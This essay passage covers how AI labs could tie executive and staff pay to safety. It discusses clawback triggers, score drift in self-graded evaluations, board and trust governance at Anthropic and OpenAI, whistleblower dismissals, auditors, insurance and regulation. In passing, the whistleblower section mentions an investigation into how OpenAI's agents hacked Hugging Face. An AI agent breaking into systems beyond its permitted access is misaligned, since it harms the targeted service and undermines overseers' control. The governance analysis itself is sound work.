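There is some experimental evidence that these tools reduce risk-taking. Harris, Mercieca, Soane and Tanaka (2018) ran a laboratory study for the Bank of England in which people chose between investment projects. Participants took less risk when a bad result could cancel their bonus, but the effect weakened when they had to reach a demanding performance target to earn the bonus. A lab that added malus to an aggressive growth target might therefore see little benefit.

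In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp modelled how a bank would respond to rules that delay bonuses. In their model, a moderate delay can lead managers to put more effort into controlling risk, but a very long one reduces that effort. Money that arrives in ten years is worth less to a manager, so bonuses become an expensive way to motivate her and the bank motivates her less. Evidence from real banks is harder to interpret, because regulators also made banks hold more capital and inspected them more closely after the crisis.

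At a lab, malus and clawback would have to cover shares as well as bonuses to have much effect. The product head would earn a bonus of $90,000 by launching the flawed model and $65,000 by waiting. If the lab could take back the whole $90,000, she would still expect to earn more by launching unless she saw at least a 28 per cent chance of losing it. If the lab could also cancel $1 million of her shares, a 2.3 per cent chance would be enough to make her wait.

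### What would trigger clawback at a lab

A catastrophe is the most obvious trigger but the least useful. The lab might no longer exist to collect the money. And if the launch raised the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, putting all $1.09 million at risk would cost the product head an expected $10,900, less than the $25,000 she gains by launching.

The lab could instead take money back whenever a released model turns out to have a serious flaw. This would happen often enough to matter, but it would punish careful teams for bad luck. It would also discourage people from looking for flaws, as a bonus for a low incident count would.

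A better trigger would be what people did and knew at the time. A lab could cancel or recover pay if someone falsified a test result, withheld one from the people deciding on a launch, skipped a required test or hid an incident. These acts are wrong whether or not harm follows, and the lab can often prove them from its records. The lab should also protect staff who promptly report their own honest mistakes. For executives, it could add a broader trigger for serious failures of risk management, as UK banks had to, because an executive can create pressure to skip a test without ordering anyone to skip it.

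Pay should be deferred long enough for concealed problems to be discovered. Three to five years might be enough to uncover a hidden test result, even if the model has been off the market for most of that time. Deferral would have to continue after employees leave, or they could escape it by moving to a rival. Rivals sometimes compensate new recruits for the pay they give up, which would weaken the threat of losing it unless the old employer could still cancel the replacement pay.

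A lab that can take back former employees' pay could also use that power to silence them. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it threaten to take away vested shares from departing staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. A vague clawback clause for "harming the company" could give a lab similar power over the people most likely to warn the public. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Any lab that adopts clawback would need to write the same protection into its terms, and to keep executives whom a warning might embarrass from deciding when to use it.

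## Who checks the numbers

A lab can take back a bonus only if somebody finds out that the score behind it was wrong. The people who know enough to find out often work for the manager whose bonus depends on that score.

### Why self-scored measures drift upward

A team's score can end up too high even when everyone is trying to grade accurately. Suppose a team grades 1,000 answers from its model and makes 40 honest mistakes, passing 20 bad answers and failing 20 good ones. These mistakes cancel out, but failures count against the team, so it rechecks them and corrects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. It has no reason to recheck the passes, so the score is now 1.5 percentage points too high.

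The next year's target will probably start from that score, so the team has to score a little higher. Earlier decisions also become precedents. Once the team has passed a doubtful answer, a slightly worse one looks doubtful instead of bad. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar at NASA. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers gradually came to accept damage to a seal because earlier flights had survived it.

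Hiring an outside auditor doesn't solve the problem if the company picks and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings taken again. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Deciding whether a model is dangerous is also much harder than taking a second reading from a chimney.

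### Safety teams and board committees

A lab's own safety team sees more than any other checker, including unreleased models and failed tests. But the lab pays the team, which can usually only advise. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a stand-in decides, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

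Anthropic also leaves the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, but *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) points out one exception. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other labs' models, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. An extra check makes sense here because a lab in a race will find that argument very tempting. However, the people who wrote the report may well be the ones who judge how heavily it relies on the argument.

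Boards of directors have more power but see much less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's safety and risk committee consisted of two directors in October 2026: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, which can halt a release. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board, and he observes the company's board meetings without a vote. But many of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

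Neither committee will have much effect on bonuses unless it has a role in deciding them. Companies usually leave executive pay to a separate compensation committee, which could pay a safety bonus in full based on management's figures even if the safety committee had doubts about them. A lab could easily fix this by requiring the safety committee to certify the safety score before bonuses are paid. It should also publish the reasons for the committee's decision, which Microsoft hasn't done for the outside review of its security bonuses.

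Sharma suggests that before each launch, boards ask the finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic seems able to afford one. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company must pay about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from September 30, or about $17 billion for 90 days. It had roughly $250 billion after the IPO.

A board may also be unable to use a power it formally has. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so the episode didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. But the firing put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares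 that valued the company at about $86 billion, and stopping a major launch would threaten the same people's money.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to keep part of its board independent of people who profit from its growth. It has five classes of shares, described in its S-1 and in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

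| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven cofounders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
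| E | Employees other than the cofounders | A few limited matters | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. The general vote elects the other three, and the founders choose them whenever a majority of the founders agree. If they can't agree, their share of the vote follows the votes of Class A. The founders lose that share once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

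The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, according to the company's announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment (Anthropic, 2026). Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the other three trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors, although the founders helped select the first ones. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is a weakness if the trustees have to judge whether a model is dangerous, but much less of one if they have to judge whether a bonus plan is sensible.

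#### How others can overrule the trust

The trust's majority depends on one of its four seats. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let Anthropic's employees decide by a vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. Without that seat, the trust and the founders have three directors each. This is presumably what Mowshowitz means by saying that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together.

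If the trustees wanted to replace directors who refused to delay a profitable launch, people with much of their savings in Anthropic's shares could have the final say over the decisive seat. Many of those people also joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, so they might side with the trust, but nobody has tested whether they would.

An empty seat has a similar effect. In early October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, which left the board split three to three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. A trust that is slow to find a director could lose its majority without anyone challenging it.

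Investors may also be able to bypass the trust by terminating it. In June, before the IPO, Fortune (2026) described a Harvard paper which noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could do this. loops found no such power in the October charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was private at the time. Stokel-Walker writes that any change to the structure now needs substantial agreement from several parties.

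Few shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement. According to Sharma, an investor or group must have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting power for a year, and must keep it until the case ends. If voting shares make up two-thirds of a company worth $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth about $100 billion. Amazon and Google own more than that, but their Class N shares have no general vote. The trustees can also enforce the agreement, as can Anthropic and the founders' company, though either of those two may be the party breaking it.

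*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It influences pay indirectly, by electing directors, who approve what executives earn. This is too slow to stop a launch planned for next week, but fast enough to influence a bonus plan that changes only once a year. The trustees could tell board candidates that they expect safety to have a fixed weight in executive pay, and replace directors who drop it.

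### Staff who report problems

Employees often notice a false score first, and they can lose their jobs for reporting it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny this and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because an IT error had left her with access to it, and that she reported this within minutes. Balesni says he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". These accounts come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).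 Koch and colleagues, who wrote it, help AI whistleblowers and take the researchers' side. They complain that OpenAI repeated its accusation without giving more evidence.

A lab needs rules about secrets because someone who knows exactly how its safeguards work could use that knowledge to bypass them, and safety researchers can be as careless as anyone else. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether OpenAI had good reason to dismiss the three.

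The dismissals probably affected other staff either way. An employee with $2 million in unvested shares, who sees a 5 per cent chance of dismissal for talking frankly to an evaluator, faces an expected loss of $100,000 and gains nothing. A prize for reporting hazards would have to be very large to outweigh that. A lab could reduce the fear of dismissal by writing down what staff may tell evaluators, and by having its board's safety committee review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect.

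Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, labs may not punish employees who work on serious risks if those employees report a major danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so the law would probably not protect an employee who reported a danger to one.

### Outside auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), more than 40 researchers propose that independent auditors verify a lab's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally.

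The proposal's four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how far readers can trust an audit. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, they get more private information and look more broadly at the company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it for advanced AI in general. They want the leading labs to reach the second soon. They say the top two are not yet feasible, so even a lab that does what they ask could deceive its auditors for now.

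To prevent gaming, they would let auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and would protect the criteria from manipulation. Auditors could then check for risks the company doesn't measure. If a lab measures only how often its model gives bad medical advice, an honest auditor who only confirmed that figure would learn nothing about the risk from biological weapons. An audit's findings would also expire when the conditions behind them changed.

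The auditors would have access to records of computing power and governance, and could interview staff. That would be enough to check a promise like OpenAI's to its Superalignment team. They could also review bonus formulas, though they would have to ask for them. The formulas could show, for example, that a product head's bonus was based 70 per cent on growth and 10 per cent on safety, which no test of the model could reveal.

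Sampling can make such checks affordable. If an auditor examines a random 5 per cent of a lab's test records, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 92 per cent when a team has falsified 50, but only 5 per cent when it has falsified one, perhaps the most important. If that one record earns the team $10,000, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000 for cheating to lose money on average. Auditors should therefore check every result that decides a launch and sample the rest.

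The hardest problem is who pays the auditor. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had paid its auditor $52 million the year before, more than half of it for services other than auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to stop labs from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and a body to supervise the auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on labs. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such payment arrangements should be in place before anyone's bonus depends on an audit. Several people behind the proposal work for organisations that already test models and would presumably gain from a larger market for audits.

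### Embedded evaluators

Auditors who visit once a year will miss a lot at a company that releases a model every few weeks. Embedded evaluators would work for an outside organisation but spend long periods inside the lab, with access close to an employee's. The closest existing model is the nuclear industry, which has resident government inspectors. Altman has called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea", and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as a commitment to accept them.

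An embedded evaluator could detect the upward drift as it happened. Each month she could take 200 of the team's graded answers, grade them again without seeing the team's marks, and report the difference. If the team passes 190 and she passes 180, the team's score is probably about five percentage points too high. The lab could subtract that gap before calculating bonuses, so the team would have no reason to grade generously.

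The evaluator would still depend on the lab. Someone has to tell her which logs to ask for, and Korbak's dismissal is unlikely to encourage employees to help. After a year of getting to know the team, she may also find it hard to write that its best model is unsafe. Rotating evaluators would help. Evaluators also need a right to publish their disagreement, because a lab that can both end their access and block their report can ignore them. Even then, they could stop a launch only by embarrassing the lab, unless the lab or the law gave them more power.

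### Insurers and liability

Insurance could turn part of a lab's risk into an annual bill. Suppose a lab wants $10 billion of cover against causing a major accident, and an insurer puts the chance of a full payout at 1 per cent a year. The expected payout is $100 million, so the insurer might charge $150 million. If better safeguards halve the chance, the price might fall to $75 million. The finance chief would see the saving every year, even without an accident. The lab could also charge each product team for its share of the premium, so a safety problem would reduce the growth team's own results.

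Nobody knows whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent. An insurer can price car accidents because there are millions of them, but to price an AI catastrophe it would have to rely on the same tests as everyone else, many of them run by the lab. It would at least risk its own money by relying on a false score.

Insurers also can't cover the worst cases. American nuclear plants have to carry insurance and share the cost of each other's accidents, a system that provides about $16 billion. A disaster that did $10 trillion of damage would cost more than 600 times as much. Large labs may not want insurance for smaller accidents either, since a company with $250 billion can pay for those itself. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly, and to require the leading labs they buy from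 to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Without such a requirement, insurers are least likely to price the risks of the labs that most need it.

Courts could charge labs for risks that nobody can insure. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the lab should pay extra damages for the catastrophe it risked. For example, a failure might do $10 million of harm but have had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion. If the lab could pay only $250 billion, victims would bear the other $750 billion. The court would add 0.1 per cent of that uncovered amount, or $750 million, to the damages. Unlike ordinary liability, this would cost shareholders more if the possible disaster were worse.

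Juries would have to estimate the figure given here as 0.1 per cent, and two reasonable juries might differ by a factor of a hundred. The proposal would also give labs a strong reason to hide near misses, so it would work only alongside a duty to report them and protection for the staff who do. Neither insurance nor liability changes anyone's bonus unless a board passes the cost on.

### What the law requires

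The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to dealing with incentives. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One of its measures is to promote a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists of such a culture include setting incentives for the staff who assess and reduce risks, and giving them enough independence, so that they are not encouraged to take excessive risks or slant their findings.

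That clause would support paying risk evaluators in cash. But it concerns the people who deal with risk, and much of the pressure to launch comes from others. A lab could follow it fully and still base 70 per cent of a product head's bonus on growth. The clause is also one example in a list, and it sets no weight for safety in anyone's pay.

California's SB 53 regulates reports and procedures but not pay. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, explains that the law lets companies design their own safeguards and gives public bodies ways to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report says California still needs to get better at independent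 evaluation. Experts who understand labs are scarce, and they change employers. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

A lab could use SB 53 to commit itself to its safety bonus by writing the bonus's weight into its published framework. California might then enforce that commitment. The lab could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons. Having to explain itself publicly might deter a lab more than the fines, which are trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

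The newest commitments are in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. President Trump called its promises "morally binding". One of its four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Two days after the signing, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. Koch and colleagues cite the dismissals as proof that companies can't police themselves.

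The promise to work with an auditor covers procedure, not pay or internal targets, though an auditor could choose to examine both. Most large American companies use a framework called COSO for their internal financial controls, which includes checking whether their targets and rewards put excessive pressure on staff. An accountant who finds that a sales manager loses half her income if she misses her quarterly target will look harder at the manager's figures. An AI lab's auditor could be just as suspicious of the person who decides that a model is ready.
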